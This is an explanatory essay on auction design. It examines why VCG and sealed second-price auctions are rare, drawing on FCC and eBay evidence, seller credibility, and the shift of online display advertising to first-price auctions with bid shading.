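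When items are substitutes, VCG also no longer discourages useful mergers. Two bidders' combined VCG profits can't exceed what they would earn as one company, because each adds less value when the other is present. Ausubel and Milgrom write in their conclusion that VCG can discourage valuable mergers even among substitutes, but their example relies on a bidder who wants only the pair, and their own theorem suggests the opposite. With substitutes, the greater worry is that bidders will merge just to stop competing. If one item is for sale and the two highest bidders value it at 10 and 8, their merger creates no value but lowers the price from 8 to the third bidder's offer.

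VCG's faults can return if even one bidder might not regard the items as substitutes. Suppose the seller has one unit of each item, at least four bidders might take part, and the seller can't rule out additive values, meaning that a package is worth the sum of its parts. Given such a bidder, some combination of additive values for the others puts the VCG outcome outside the core. Under similar conditions, there are also combinations of values that make revenue fall when a bidder joins, and that make collusion among losers or false-name bidding profitable.

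These theorems show only that complements can cause problems, and often they don't. If bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at $0.5 billion and bid truthfully, bidder 1, who still wants only the pair, wins it and pays the $1 billion that the losers offered. This outcome is in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom reply that a seller usually doesn't know the bidders' values when choosing the rules, so the possibility of a disastrous result is enough to deter it from using VCG.

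In VCG's defence, it works well when items are substitutes, and other market mechanisms also struggle when they aren't. Milgrom showed in 2000 that, under much the same conditions, prices that equate supply and demand are guaranteed to exist only if the items are substitutes. Suppose that bidder 1 wants the pair for $2 billion, and that one other bidder would pay $1.5 billion for either licence but has no use for both. Bidder 1 should win. To keep the other bidder from buying, each licence must cost at least $1.5 billion, but then the pair costs at least $3 billion and bidder 1 won't buy it, so no pair of licence prices works. However, sellers allow package bids mainly to deal with complements, so VCG works well in the case where package bids are less useful.

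VCG prices can look unfair even when the items are substitutes. Suppose that two bidders compete for two identical items. Bidder 1 offers 12 for one and 13 for both, while bidder 2 offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item and pays what a second item would have been worth to the other, so bidder 1 pays 20 − 12 = 8 and bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1. The outcome is in the core, so nobody can strike a better deal with the seller, but it would still be difficult to explain to bidder 1 why it pays more than bidder 2 when both offered the same amount for one item.

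### How often the faults appear

Few sellers have used VCG for packages, so there are few real outcomes to check. The best evidence comes from the assignment stage of the US incentive auction, where mobile operators bid for particular frequencies. *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017) examines all 228 VCG auctions in that stage, treating the bids as the bidders' true values. In 38 of them, or one in six, payments were too low to be in the core. In three, the winners paid nothing although a competitor had made a positive bid. Ausubel and colleagues, who had worked on the incentive auction, knew of no earlier case of this in practice.

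One of the three covered De Kalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. The spectrum consisted of seven adjacent blocks, labelled A to G. Dish Network had won the right to one block, and T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular to three each. The rules required each company's blocks to be next to one another. Dish bid $237,000 for G and nothing for A. T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for BCD, and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for EFG. T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular won those blocks, and Dish got A.

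Dish could have had G only if both of the others had moved. Without T-Mobile's bids, U.S. Cellular would still have taken G. Without U.S. Cellular's bids, T-Mobile would still have taken BCD, and the only single block that Dish could then have had without splitting up U.S. Cellular's three was A. Neither T-Mobile nor U.S. Cellular kept Dish out of G by itself, so both paid zero, like bidders 2 and 3 in the example. For the outcome to be in the core, they would have had to pay at least $237,000 between them. The complementarity came from the rule about adjacent blocks. No company had said that it valued a package more than its parts.

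The sums were small. With the same bids, core payments would have raised the stage's revenue by about 3.25%, from $135.9 million to $140.3 million. The stage brought in only about 0.7% of what operators paid in the whole auction, because most of them had no strong preference between frequencies. These figures suggest that VCG outcomes outside the core are fairly common when bidders' interests interlock, but rarely severe. We can't tell from them how large the losses would be in a main sale, where billions of dollars depend on which company wins which licences.

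Canada's regulator has published the bids from its main package auctions of 2014 and 2015, but these are harder to interpret. The regulator used a core-selecting payment rule in both, so the actual payments could not fall below the core calculated from the bids. To calculate what VCG would have charged, one must also assume that bidders would have bid the same way under it, although VCG rewards truthful bidding and core-selecting rules often reward bidding below true value.

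This problem can also arise in advertising. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) describes auctions of the slots in an advertising break and finds that its pod example, in which several slots are for sale together, is equivalent to the zero-revenue case. For example, an advertiser with one long video might compete with two others whose videos each fill half of the time.

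### The burden of computation

Package bidding is also a lot of work for bidders. With n different items, a bidder could bid on 2ⁿ − 1 packages, which is 1,023 for 10 items and more than a million for 20. Bidders rarely want them all, but valuing even a few dozen can take a company a long time.

The auctioneer must then find the combination of bids with the highest total value. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, though many real cases are manageable. In a first-price package auction, the auctioneer solves it once, but under VCG the auctioneer must solve it again without each winner in turn to calculate the payments. An auction with 30 winners therefore requires solving 31 problems.

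If the auctioneer settles for a nearly optimal allocation, bidders may gain by misreporting. Suppose two items are for sale and the auctioneer uses a shortcut that accepts the highest bid first, then the next-highest bid for items still available. Bidder 1 offers 10 for the pair, bidder 2 values item A at 8, and bidder 3 values item B at 8. If everyone bids truthfully, the shortcut gives the pair to bidder 1, although bidders 2 and 3 value the items at 16 in total. Bidder 2 can do better by offering 11 for A. The auctioneer then accepts that bid first and bidder 3's next. Bidder 2's payment, calculated with the same shortcut, is the 10 that the others would have got without bidder 2, minus the 8 that bidder 3 now gets, so bidder 2 pays 2 for an item it values at 8.

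*Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) quantifies the pricing errors that helped to rule out VCG for the FCC's purchase of television licences. With 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals used to calculate a payment would change that payment by 20 times the value of an average station. The stations left on the air had to satisfy more than a million interference constraints.

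Milgrom and Segal also report simulations of a version of the problem small enough for VCG to be computed. VCG took more than 90 days of processor time on average, while the descending clock auction that the FCC adopted took less than an hour and a half. The clock auction's loss of station value averaged only 5% above the efficient minimum, and it paid stations 24% less on average than VCG would have.

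But computational difficulty can't fully explain why VCG is rare. Chile has used combinatorial auctions to buy school milk, and London has used them for bus routes. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that small combinatorial auctions like these are technically feasible, and that sellers have chosen other payment rules even where they could have computed VCG prices.

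## Why truthful bidding breaks down outside a single, isolated auction

Sellers rarely use a sealed second-price auction even for a single item, where package bids play no role. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) attribute this to fear of cheating and especially to bidders' reasons for not bidding their true values. Rothkopf later extended the argument to VCG with a list of thirteen objections.

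The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy defines a bidder's gain as v − p, its value minus the price. This assumes that the bidder knows v, can afford to pay it, and loses nothing if others learn it. The proof also assumes that no other sale will follow. Most of the objections concern cases where one of these assumptions is false. Some are more serious for strategy-proof auctions than for first-price ones, which may help explain which auctions sellers choose, while others apply to almost any auction.

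### Bids that outsiders can read

In Rothkopf's main example, a government agency uses a second-price auction to hire a builder and opens the bids in public. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. A company whose true cost is $100 million bids that amount, the next bid is $150 million, and the company expects a $50 million profit. But it still has to negotiate with licensing boards, banks, subcontractors and unions, which all now know it has $50 million to spare. A bid of $140 million would have won at the same price and revealed a gain of only $10 million.

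Bidders who foresee this will stop bidding truthfully, and the cost then falls on whoever runs the auction. Rothkopf cites a result from the 1990 paper: if outsiders capture a fixed share of the gain that the bids reveal, bidders adjust their bids enough to recover all of it on average. In the earlier example of a sale to two bidders with values between 0 and 1, if outsiders get half of the difference between the winner's bid and the price, the winner in effect pays the average of the two bids. This rule is halfway between first-price and second-price, and in equilibrium each bidder offers two-thirds of its value. The seller's average revenue drops from 1/3 to 2/9, the outsiders collect the missing 1/9, and the bidders earn what they did before.

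A large gap between bid and price can also embarrass a government. When New Zealand sold spectrum by second-price auction, one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. An English auction might have raised no more, but it would not have revealed how much the winners were willing to pay. Rothkopf thinks this embarrassment could be the main concern when a government sells very valuable assets, and a minor one in industrial purchasing with many competitors and less at stake.

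One reply is to encrypt the bids, so that a computer can work out the winner and the price without anybody seeing the winning bid. As of 2007, Rothkopf knew of no second-price auction that had done this, and of no practical way to do it for VCG in general. Brandt and Sandholm studied the strictest form of privacy, in which bidders work out the outcome by exchanging messages, without trusting an auctioneer or relying on a code being hard to break. They found this possible for a first-price auction, though it can take a huge number of rounds, and impossible for a second-price auction with more than two bidders. Designers who accept weaker privacy guarantees have more options.

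Buyers on eBay already give their maximum bids to a proxy, a program that bids on their behalf. Juda and Parkes (2009), in *An options-based solution to the sequential auction problem*, report that listings worth $44 billion closed on eBay in 2005. Secrecy therefore can't matter much to most shoppers, but it may matter more to a builder, who has to bargain with others after winning, as shoppers seldom do. Buyers who use a proxy also don't necessarily tell it the truth. Sandholm (2000), in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*, lists the failure of proxy agents to promote truth-telling among the limitations of the Vickrey auction.

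### Losers who stay at home

In a strategy-proof auction, a truthful bid is never worse than any other bid, but it may be no better. Rothkopf gives an example of a second-price auction with two bidders. Bidder 1's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and bidder 2's anywhere between 5 and 10. If bidder 1's value is below 5, a truthful bid will lose to any truthful bid from bidder 2, so bidder 1 may as well not bid.

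Bidder 1 expects to gain 0.42 whether it always bids truthfully or bids only when it could win, but the seller earns less in the second case. Half of the time, bidder 1's value is below 5. Bidder 2 then pays 2.5 on average if bidder 1 bids truthfully, and nothing if bidder 1 stays away. The other half of the time, both values lie between 5 and 10, and the lower one averages 6.67. Expected revenue is therefore (2.5 + 6.67)/2 = 4.58 if bidder 1 always bids, but (0 + 6.67)/2 = 3.33 if it bids only when it could win. Bidder 2 gains the 1.25 that the seller loses.

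The higher revenue depends on bidding being free. If bidding costs anything at all, bidder 1 strictly prefers to stay out when its value is below 5, and the higher revenue no longer comes from an equilibrium. A reserve price of 5 would more than make up for the lost revenue, raising 5.83 on average, but the seller would need to know the range of bidder 2's values, and bidders often know more about their own industry than the seller does.

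Rothkopf notes that first-price auctions don't have this weakness. The winner pays its own bid, so bidder 2 could profit from a weak rival's absence only by bidding low. But a low bid would give that rival a chance of winning, and so a reason to turn up.

### Why bidding rings hold together

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete. Suppose an item is worth $100 to bidder A and $90 to bidder B, and A promises B a bribe for letting A win it for $10. Under second-price rules, A still bids $100 and B bids $10. If B breaks the deal and bids $90, A wins anyway, can tell from the price that B cheated, and keeps the bribe. To win the item, B would have to bid more than $100, and would then pay $100 for something worth $90.

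Under first-price rules, the first bidder has to bid $10 to get the item for $10. The second can then bid $11, win, and gain $79, and the first can't go to court because the agreement is illegal. A bribe of more than $79 would remove the temptation, but the scheme is worth only $80 to the first bidder, whose gain rises from $10 with honest bidding to $90 before the bribe. Rothkopf concludes that rings are somewhat less likely in first-price auctions.

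Bidding rings are as stable in English auctions as in sealed second-price auctions, because the stronger bidder can keep bidding if the weaker one breaks the deal. English auctions without a reserve price also lose revenue when weak bidders stay away. Sellers still use English auctions constantly, so neither problem can generally explain why sealed second-price auctions are rare. The exposure of the winner's value seems to be a better explanation, since English auctions avoid it.

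### Markets with buyers and sellers

VCG can also run a deficit when it sets prices for buyers and sellers together. Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 4 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer pays 4, the cost it imposes on the seller, and the seller receives 10, the value it provides to the buyer. The market operator must cover the difference of 6.

Rothkopf accepts that no perfectly efficient mechanism would need a smaller subsidy than VCG. But taxes or fees have to fund that subsidy, and they distort decisions elsewhere. The claim that VCG is efficient leaves those distortions out. If buyers paid their own bids and sellers received their own asking prices, the market would never run at a loss, although both sides would misstate what the goods are worth to them and some worthwhile trades would fail.

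Buyers and sellers can also collude against the operator. If a power station and a factory connect to the electricity grid at the same point, both can exaggerate their quantities and collect larger VCG payments. The false supply and the false demand cancel out, so the operator would have to meter each separately to detect the exaggeration.

### Bidders who don't know what the item is worth

Costly valuations, tight budgets and future auctions also complicate bidding under first-price rules, so they can't by themselves explain why a seller would choose those rules. But they make strategy-proof rules less attractive, because they weaken an advantage of second-price auctions. Those auctions are supposed to spare bidders the effort of thinking about rivals, which first-price bidders have to do anyway.

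Finding out what an item is worth often costs money. Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, give the example of companies bidding to deliver a parcel. A company has to plan a route before it knows its costs, and with more computing it can find a cheaper route. For a simpler case, suppose that an item is worth either 0 or 10 to a bidder, with equal chances, and that an investigation costing 2 would settle which. A bidder who doesn't investigate does best to bid the average, 5. Whether to investigate depends on the competition:

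| Highest rival bid | Expected gain without investigating | Expected gain after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 |

The investigation is worth its cost only if the highest rival bid is between 4 and 6. If that bid is lower, the bidder should buy without investigating, and if it is higher, the bidder should give up. It is still best to bid one's estimate truthfully, but no single level of spending on the estimate is best against all rival bids. Sandholm had already pointed out that the second-price auction therefore no longer has a dominant strategy.

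Bidders may even spend money on estimating one another's values. Delivery companies with similar software, for example, can work out each other's likely costs. Larson and Sandholm show that bidders may do such research even in English auctions, where they can learn about their rivals by watching the bidding. Ausubel and Milgrom's first argument for VCG was that bidders gain nothing from this research.

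Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, asked whether any single-item auction still has a dominant strategy when bidders must pay to learn their values. They assumed that values are private and independent, that the rules involve no randomness, and that losers pay nothing. Under these assumptions, bidders always have a dominant strategy if the seller approaches them one at a time, each with a take-it-or-leave-it price. In some settings, no other type of auction gives them one. For example, the bidder in the table should investigate when offered a price of 5, whatever the others have done. However, the first bidder to accept gets the item, even if a later bidder would have paid more.

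Although an English auction doesn't restore the dominant strategy, it can save bidders some of the expense of valuation. Once the price passes 6, the bidder in the table can drop out without investigating. Thompson and Leyton-Brown's slides, *DS Auction Design for Deliberative Agents* (2011), report that when valuation is costly, the second-price auction is the most efficient sealed-bid format but is less efficient than an ascending auction. If valuation costs were the only consideration, a seller who wanted efficiency would therefore switch to an ascending auction rather than to first-price sealed bids.

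These costs may also explain some of the sniping on auction sites. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, argues that a sensible bidder won't pay for an exact estimate that might make no difference. An early rival bid could prompt that bidder to think harder and raise their maximum bid, so rivals wait until the end to bid.

### Bidders who can't pay their full value

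Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million. The bidder stopped when the price reached $65 million, and the seller could not know that the licence was worth more to that bidder. In a sealed second-price auction of one item, bidding the budget is still a simple best strategy for such a bidder, but the licence may go to someone who values it at only $70 million.

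When several units are for sale, a bidder may have no strategy that is best against all rival bids. For example, consider a multi-unit Vickrey auction in which a bidder values each of two identical units at 10 but has only 10 to spend. If the only rival offers 9 for a first unit and nothing for a second, winning both units costs the bidder 9 and brings a gain of 11, while winning one costs nothing and brings a gain of 10. The bidder should therefore try to win both, which requires offering more than 9 for the second unit. But if the rival offers 9 for each unit, that same offer wins both at a total price of 18, which the bidder can't pay. The best offer for the second unit therefore depends on the rival's bids, as it would in a manipulable auction.

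Budgets also constrain bidders in first-price auctions, but less often, because these bidders shade their bids below their values. For example, a $65 million budget does not affect a bidder who values the item at $85 million but would bid only $60 million.

### The next auction

An item's value to a bidder can depend on what will be for sale later, so she may have to guess what other people will bid even when each auction is strategy-proof by itself. In an example that Rothkopf takes from Adam Juda, Alice mixes concrete and would pay up to $1,000 for a ton of sand before Wednesday. Bob will sell one ton by second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Alice is confident of getting Tuesday's sand for $600, she should bid only $600 on Monday, because a bid of $1,000 might win at $800, which is $200 more than she needed to spend. If she expects Tuesday's price to be above $1,000,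 she should bid $1,000 on Monday.

Selling related items separately also brings back the risk of winning only part of a package. Juda and Parkes imagine a buyer who values a games console at $200, a game at $30, and the two together at $250. A buyer who pays $210 for the console, counting on half of the extra $20 from owning both, will lose money if the game then costs more than $40. A single VCG auction for all the items would solve this, but all the buyers and sellers would have to take part at the same time, and eBay's users come and go.

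Juda and Parkes propose that sellers auction options instead of goods. A buyer tells a proxy how much each item or combination is worth and when the buyer will leave the market. The proxy collects options until then, uses the most profitable ones, and returns the rest. It also matches prices, so the buyer pays the lowest price at which a bid could have won an equivalent item during the buyer's stay. For example, Alice might report that an item is worth $1,000 to her and that she will leave on Wednesday. If the best rival bids were $800 on Monday and $600 on Tuesday, she would pay $600.

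Truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy for buyers again. Juda and Parkes used eBay sales of one model of Dell monitor in the summer of 2005 to estimate, conservatively, that the scheme would raise efficiency by about 4% and revenue by about 9%. The scheme requires sellers to wait for their money until the buyer leaves, to report honestly when they are available, and to have no use for the goods themselves. Proxies can also tie up goods by holding options they never use.

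Options don't help when bids affect later sales. Pieroth and Sandholm note that companies buying supplies use the bids from one auction to set reserve prices, or more sophisticated terms, in the next. Suppose a supplier with costs of $100 bids truthfully and wins at $150. Next year the buyer refuses to pay more than $110, and the supplier's profit falls from $50 to $10. A first bid of $140 would also have won at $150, and it would have revealed much less about the supplier's costs.

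Suppliers in a first-price auction have a similar reason to bid high. Their bids already include a profit margin, but a buyer who knows roughly how large these margins are can subtract them to estimate the suppliers' costs. In both formats, a supplier could safely ignore next year's auction only if the buyer credibly promised not to use this year's bids.

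## The case for first-price auctions

The winner of a sealed second-price auction has to trust the seller to report the price honestly. Suppose two bidders offer $15 and $10. The winner should pay $10, but a seller who invents a third bid of $14 can charge $14 instead. The winner sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell whether the $14 bid was real. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it can check that the price is right. Vickrey noted this in 1961, calling the first-price auction "automatically self-policing".

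Economists used to credit Vickrey with inventing the second-price auction, but Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found that a firm in Northampton, Massachusetts, had used it to sell stamps by mail in 1893. The New York dealer William P. Brown explained the rule in an 1897 catalogue. If collectors bid $1.60, $2 and $10 for a lot, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10, the lowest price that would have won if all three had bid in person. Herbert Trenchard, who collects stamp catalogues, estimates that at least several hundred companies had run such sales by the time Vickrey published.

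Some auctioneers cheated by overcharging winning bidders. Former auctioneer Jeff Purser told Lucking-Reiley that his firm promised to charge postal bidders one step above the second-highest bid, and at first it kept that promise. Then, with a bank loan due the next day, he charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Purser's wife, who ran the business with him, said she would agree only if their next catalogue promised the lower price "unless we need the money". Purser redid the invoices and decided to leave the business.

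Trenchard bids cautiously by post unless he trusts the company, partly because a very high bid might prompt the dealer to re-examine the lot and withdraw it. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common cheating was. Most postal stamp sales have used the second-price rule since the 1930s, so collectors evidently trusted many dealers enough to keep bidding.

### Sealed, strategy-proof or credible

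Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, work out which auctions a seller has no reason to rig. In their model, the seller contacts bidders privately, one at a time, as if by telephone. Each bidder knows what was said in its own calls, whether it won and what it paid. The seller may break the rules only if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of values for the other bidders would have produced the same observation under the announced rules. Akbarpour and Li call such a deviation safe. In slightly simplified notation, a deviation is safe if, for every bidder i and all possible values v, there are values v̂₋ᵢ for the other bidders such that

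oᵢ(deviation, v) = oᵢ(rules, (vᵢ, v̂₋ᵢ))

where oᵢ is everything that bidder i observes. An auction is credible if no safe deviation would raise the seller's expected revenue.

Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders draw private values independently from the same distribution and that only the winner pays. They compare auctions that would maximise expected revenue if the seller followed the rules, which requires the right reserve price. Each of the three familiar formats then has two desirable properties and lacks the third:

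| | Sealed bids, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending (English) | No | Yes | Yes |

No auction in this class has all three. Suppose a winning bid of $15 in a sealed-bid auction sometimes costs the winner $10 and sometimes $14, depending on the other bids. The winner can't see those bids, so the seller can charge $14 every time. To prevent this overcharging, the price must depend only on the winner's own bid, which in effect makes it a first-price auction. But a bidder whose price rises with its own bid has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to it. A fixed take-it-or-leave-it price would be credible and strategy-proof, but it raises less money because it makes no use of competition between bidders.

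An ascending auction avoids the problem because the seller never learns how high the winner would have gone. Take again two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the best reserve price is 0.5. Suppose one drops out at 0.6. The seller could pretend that this bidder is still active and push the price to 0.7. But the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, so the chance that this bidder also quits and the item goes unsold is one in four. Expected revenue would be 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 the seller would get by stopping.

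Without the reserve price, the seller could gain by inventing bids. If the first bidder dropped out at 0.2, pushing the price to 0.5 would succeed 62.5% of the time and bring in 0.31 on average, more than the 0.2 from selling at once. Auctioneers call such invented bids chandelier bids, and Christie's and Sotheby's may legally make them.

Strategy-proofness matters more than credibility when bidders are inexperienced, and less when they are anonymous or want their bids kept private, so Akbarpour and Li don't claim that credibility should always come first. An auction that has to finish within milliseconds, as in online advertising, has no time for an ascending price, so the choice is between a first-price and a second-price auction.

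Cryptography offers another solution. Bidders can publish coded commitments to their bids before any bid is revealed, so the seller can't add a bid after reading the others. Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, credit earlier work on commitments with resolving the trilemma for a single item. They study markets for computing services that share limited capacity, and their calculations suggest that the operator may gain little by cheating there. Inserting fake bidders raised the operator's revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value created, and misquoting prices raised it by at most 0.02%.

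### Ways to rig a first-price auction

The self-policing argument assumes that everybody knows the reserve price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the argument fails if the best reserve depends on a cost only the seller knows. In the paper's example, each of two bidders values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no costs should set a reserve of 1, and a bidder who values the item at 2 then offers 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2.

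Suppose the seller has no costs and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time, the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the offer of 5/3. The seller's average revenue is then 1.83 instead of 1.67, and neither bidder can detect the lie. In this small example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, which earns just as much when the seller has no costs. With a continuous range of values and costs, Banchio and colleagues prove that no sealed-bid auction can be both credible and revenue-maximising.

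The English auction remains credible in their model. A seller can also make a first-price auction safe by announcing the reserve price publicly, which prevents the seller from quoting different reserves to different people. This is easy for a government but harder for a broker who phones potential buyers of a house. If buyers suspect that they are being quoted different reserves, they bid less, so the seller is worse off for being unable to rule this out.

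Sellers can also invent competitors. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction with values between 0 and 1, each bidder offers half of its value when there are two bidders and three-quarters when there are four. If a seller with two real bidders registers two fake ones and announces four bidders, a bidder with a value of 0.8 raises its offer from 0.4 to 0.6. Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, shows that concealing the number of bidders solves this problem. Among revenue-maximising auctions in which no buyer can pay more than the item is worth to it, the first-price auction with a hidden number of bidders is essentially the only one in which neither the seller nor a buyer can profit from using false names.

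The English auction fails Zeng's test because the test allows for a seller who knows what buyers are willing to pay, whereas in Akbarpour and Li's model the seller knows only what the bidding has revealed. False bidders, or shills, are a practical concern in English auctions. Zeng cites a 2020 estimate that about 9% of bidders in a sample of eBay's car auctions were shills, and that shills appeared in 22% of listings.

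### How advertising came back to first-price

Online advertising began with first-price auctions, abandoned them, and later returned to them in a different part of the market. GoTo, later renamed Overture, started selling search ads in 1997. It ranked advertisers by bid and charged each one the amount it had bid for every click. PPC Land's *first price*, a trade-press history, reports that advertisers changed their bids as often as the system allowed, which made prices swing.

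The earlier example of Google's search ads shows why. The top slot brings 100 clicks and the second 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 3. The third will pay up to 3, so the second can secure a slot by bidding 3.01, and the first takes the top slot with 3.02. But the second would rather pay 3.03 for the top slot, the first then bids 3.04, and the price climbs. At about 4, the second does better to drop back to 3.01 and take the lower slot. The first then cuts its bid to 3.02 and the cycle starts again, so no fixed set of bids is stable. The generalized second-price auction, which Google introduced in 2002, reduced the incentive to keep adjusting because advertisers no longer paid their own bids. Overture later adopted it too.

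Display ads, the banners and videos on other websites, developed separately. Exchanges auction each impression, meaning one showing of an ad to one visitor, while the page loads. At first they mostly used second-price rules. These rules became a disadvantage with header bidding, in which a website asks several exchanges for a price at once and takes the highest. Suppose an exchange holds bids of $8, $5 and $3. Under a second-price rule it submits $5.01 and loses to a rival exchange that submits its best bid of $6 in full, so the advertiser willing to pay $8 doesn't get the impression. Digiday reported that independent exchanges using first-price rules could often beat Google's exchange in this way.

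Buyers also had reason to distrust the exchanges. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade report that some exchanges raised the minimum price after seeing the bids, which has the same effect as the invented $14 bid. By then, several exchanges were already testing first-price auctions. Google announced its own switch in March 2019. *Simplifying programmatic* (Cox, 2019), a post on Google's blog, gave simplicity and transparency as the reasons and said that no buyer's bid would be shared with another buyer before the auction. Google also gave up its "last look", which, according to The Drum (2019), had let Google's own ad-buying platforms place the winning bid after an auction. By December, all traffic on Google's ad exchange used a first-price auction, according to its release notes (Google, 2019). The switch did not affect search ads or YouTube.

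The switch did not end the suspicion. PPC Land reports that the advertising company Teads has sued Google, alleging that a secret programme for raising and lowering advertisers' bids in second-price auctions was rewritten in 2019 so that it would keep working after the change. Google denies the allegations. A first-price rule lets a bidder check that it paid what it bid, but an advertiser who bids through an intermediary also has to trust the intermediary to pass on the right bid.

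### Why competing exchanges converge

Header bidding is one reason for an exchange to switch to first-price auctions. Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng (2020), in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?*, offer another that would hold even if each impression went through only one exchange. Their key assumption is that advertisers use the same bidding strategy on every exchange, so they respond to the average of all the exchanges' rules.

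Take two exchanges of equal size and, again, two bidders with values between 0 and 1. If both exchanges use second-price rules, bidders are truthful. If exchange A alone switches, a winner pays its own bid half of the time and the rival's bid the other half, and in equilibrium everyone bids two-thirds of their value. Average revenue per auction is then:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
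| Both second-price | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A first-price, B second-price | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Both first-price | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Exchange A gains by switching to first-price rules because it collects the highest bid, but bidders respond by shading their bids, which also reduces what B collects. B must then switch to recover its share, and both end up earning what they did at the start. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that, without reserve prices, the only equilibrium is for every exchange to use first-price rules. When each exchange can choose a reserve price, total revenue varies, but all exchanges still choose first-price rules in any equilibrium where they don't randomise. The first-price equilibrium maximises neither the exchanges' combined revenue nor the total value created.

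Paes Leme and Sivan, who worked at Google Research, concede that large, sophisticated buyers tailor their bids to each exchange. They argue that many smaller ones don't, because they track results across the whole market and a separate strategy for each exchange wouldn't be worthwhile. If every buyer tailored its bids, revenue would be the same under either rule and the gain in the table would vanish. If the model is right, an exchange would switch to first-price auctions whether or not they are better for the market as a whole, so their spread is little evidence either way.

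### Bids and revenue after the switch

Bidders should respond to first-price rules by shading their bids enough to leave the seller's average revenue roughly unchanged, but at first they didn't. Goke and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, compared websites that switched at different times and found that prices immediately rose by 35% to 75%. The increase faded after some of the later switches. Bigler (2019), in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, reported that Google's own tests showed a "neutral to positive" effect on websites' total revenue. However, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) mentions exchanges that reported significant losses.

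Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, found that bids fell by only about 5% on average after a platform switched to first-price auctions in early 2019. They used individual bids and compared the same ads in the same positions. Prices and revenue on one large website rose after the switch and returned to their earlier levels after about five weeks, but given the small drop in bids, this does not show that bidders learned to shade within a few weeks.

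To judge whether that was enough, they worked out what each bid implied about the bidder's value. Suppose an advertiser bids $4 and wins half of the time, when $3 would have won 40% of the time. Bidding $4 makes sense only if the impression is worth at least $8, since at any lower value the $3 bid would earn more on average. If the advertiser bid only $5 for the same impression before the switch, when bidding its true value was best, it is now shading too little. By this measure, bids for about three-quarters of the ads were still shaded too little three months after the switch. On average, the value implied by an ad's bids was at least 30% higher than before the switch.

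The sample covers only long-running ads from a few bidders, who may not have been paying attention to them. Something else must have brought prices down, perhaps better shading on new ads or by other bidders. A market's average price can therefore return to the level theory predicts while many bidders are still making mistakes.

Software has since taken over much of the work. Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020), in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, describe a system at Verizon Media that uses a week of past auctions to estimate how the chance of winning rises with the bid. It then picks the bid b that maximises

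(V − b) × Pr(win with b)

where V is the value of the impression to the advertiser. For example, if V is $8 and the chance of winning is b/(1 + b), the best bid is $2, which wins two-thirds of the time and earns $4 on average. A bid of $4 would win 80% of the time but earn only $3.20. Shading reduced the price per impression to about 55% of what unshaded bids would have cost. Explicitly maximising profit earned advertisers 7% more than bidding the most likely winning price.

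Exchanges offered shading services too, although they earn more when bids are high. Pan and colleagues tried one and found that it mostly cut bids by about 10%, which was too little for their purposes. Researchers are still refining these tools. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026), for instance, deals with advertisers who have limited budgets in a changing market.

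### Buying supplies with package bids

First-price rules are also common when companies buy supplies through combinatorial auctions. Suppose a manufacturer needs trucks on two routes that together form a round trip. Carrier 1 asks $60,000 for either route but only $90,000 for both, because its trucks would not return empty. Carrier 2 asks $50,000 for the first route, and carrier 3 asks $55,000 for the second. The manufacturer hires carrier 1 for both routes and pays $90,000.

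Sandholm's company CombineNet ran auctions of this kind, and in *Expressive Commerce and Its Application to Sourcing* (2007) he reported that it had handled $35 billion of purchases and saved buyers $4.4 billion, or about 13%. These savings can't be credited to the first-price rule alone, because suppliers could also offer packages, discounts and alternative products that an ordinary auction would not have accepted.

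The first-price rule suits the way companies buy. A manager may decide, after seeing the bids, that relying on one carrier is too risky. The cheapest way to use two is to hire carriers 2 and 3 for $105,000, so the manager can see that the extra security costs $15,000. Each carrier's price stays the same whatever restrictions the manager tries. Under VCG, each new restriction could change what every winner receives, and carriers could no longer safely bid truthfully if the manager based the restrictions on the bids.

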